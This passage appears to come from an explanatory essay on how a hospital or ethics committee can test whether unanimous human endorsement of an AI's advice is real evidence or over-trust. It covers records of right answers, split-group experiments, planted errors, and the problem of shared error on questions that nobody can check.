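Finally, if the hospital later learns which answers were right, it can use its record of past cases to measure how much more often the AI is right when the doctors all agree with it. This doesn't require assuming that anyone's errors are independent. Suppose the AI gave 140 right and 60 wrong answers, and the doctors unanimously endorsed 70 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 85 unanimously endorsed answers, 70 were right, or 82%, compared with 70% of all the AI's answers. Unanimity in this group is useful evidence, though far weaker than the figure of 18,000 to 1. The record can mislead if the hospital learns the truth only in some cases. For example, if it does biopsies only when the doctors endorse a diagnosis of cancer, it will rarely discover the cancers that they and the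 AI both missed.

None of these results separates over-trust from reasonable deference, since both lead people to follow advice they haven't checked. To tell them apart, the hospital has to find out what the doctors believe about the AI and on what evidence. It could show half of them a record in which the AI was right on 90 of 100 similar scans, and the other half one in which it was right on 60. Doctors who defer reasonably should rate the AI as less accurate if they saw the worse record, and be more willing to overrule it when they have evidence of their own. If both halves put its accuracy at 95%, the half who saw the worse record clearly over-trust it.

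### When nobody can check the answer

Some questions have no equivalent of a biopsy to show whether an answer was right. Suppose ten members of a hospital ethics committee endorse an AI's recommendation to give a scarce organ to the younger of two patients, or ten advisers endorse its view of which climate policy will turn out best for people living in 200 years. Nobody can record how often they endorse wrong answers to such questions, so nobody can work out how strongly their unanimity supports the AI's answer.

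Several of the tests still work, because they measure the AI's influence without using the right answer. Private answers show whether the committee already favoured the younger patient. Withholding the advice shows how much the recommendation changed. Schroeder and colleagues' study of community conversations, described earlier, measured GPT-4's influence this way.

Giving two similar committees opposite AI recommendations can reveal more. If the AI recommends the younger patient for the organ to one committee and the older patient to the other, and each committee unanimously agrees with it, then unanimity on this question is clearly poor evidence of the right choice. If both committees choose the younger patient, the AI's recommendation didn't decide the matter, although both could still be wrong.

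Planted errors are harder to use, since people may dispute what counts as one. Investigators can still plant a contradiction or a false statement of fact and see whether anyone objects. They can also check whether members apply their reasons consistently. A member who endorsed the recommendation because younger patients have more years ahead of them should be able to say whether the same reason decides between patients aged 40 and 41. If she has no idea, she may have been deferring, whereas a considered answer shows that she has at least thought about the principle, whether or not it is true.

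Long-range questions sometimes contain shorter ones. An AI that predicts the effects of a policy over 200 years can also predict its effects over two, and the advisers can compare those predictions with what happens. A good record over two years is some reason to listen to the AI, but the later effects may depend on factors that the two-year predictions didn't test.

Shared error is the hardest explanation to rule out. The committee and the AI may have absorbed the same assumptions from the same culture, and every member may hold them sincerely and argue for them well. *Later ground truth* would expose this in medicine but can't here. The best available protection is to choose reviewers who are likely to make different mistakes. *Value of independence between experts* argues that groups with a greater range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a claim in error. If ten people from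 very different moral traditions all favour the younger patient before they see the AI's recommendation, a shared mistake is less likely, though nobody can say by how much.
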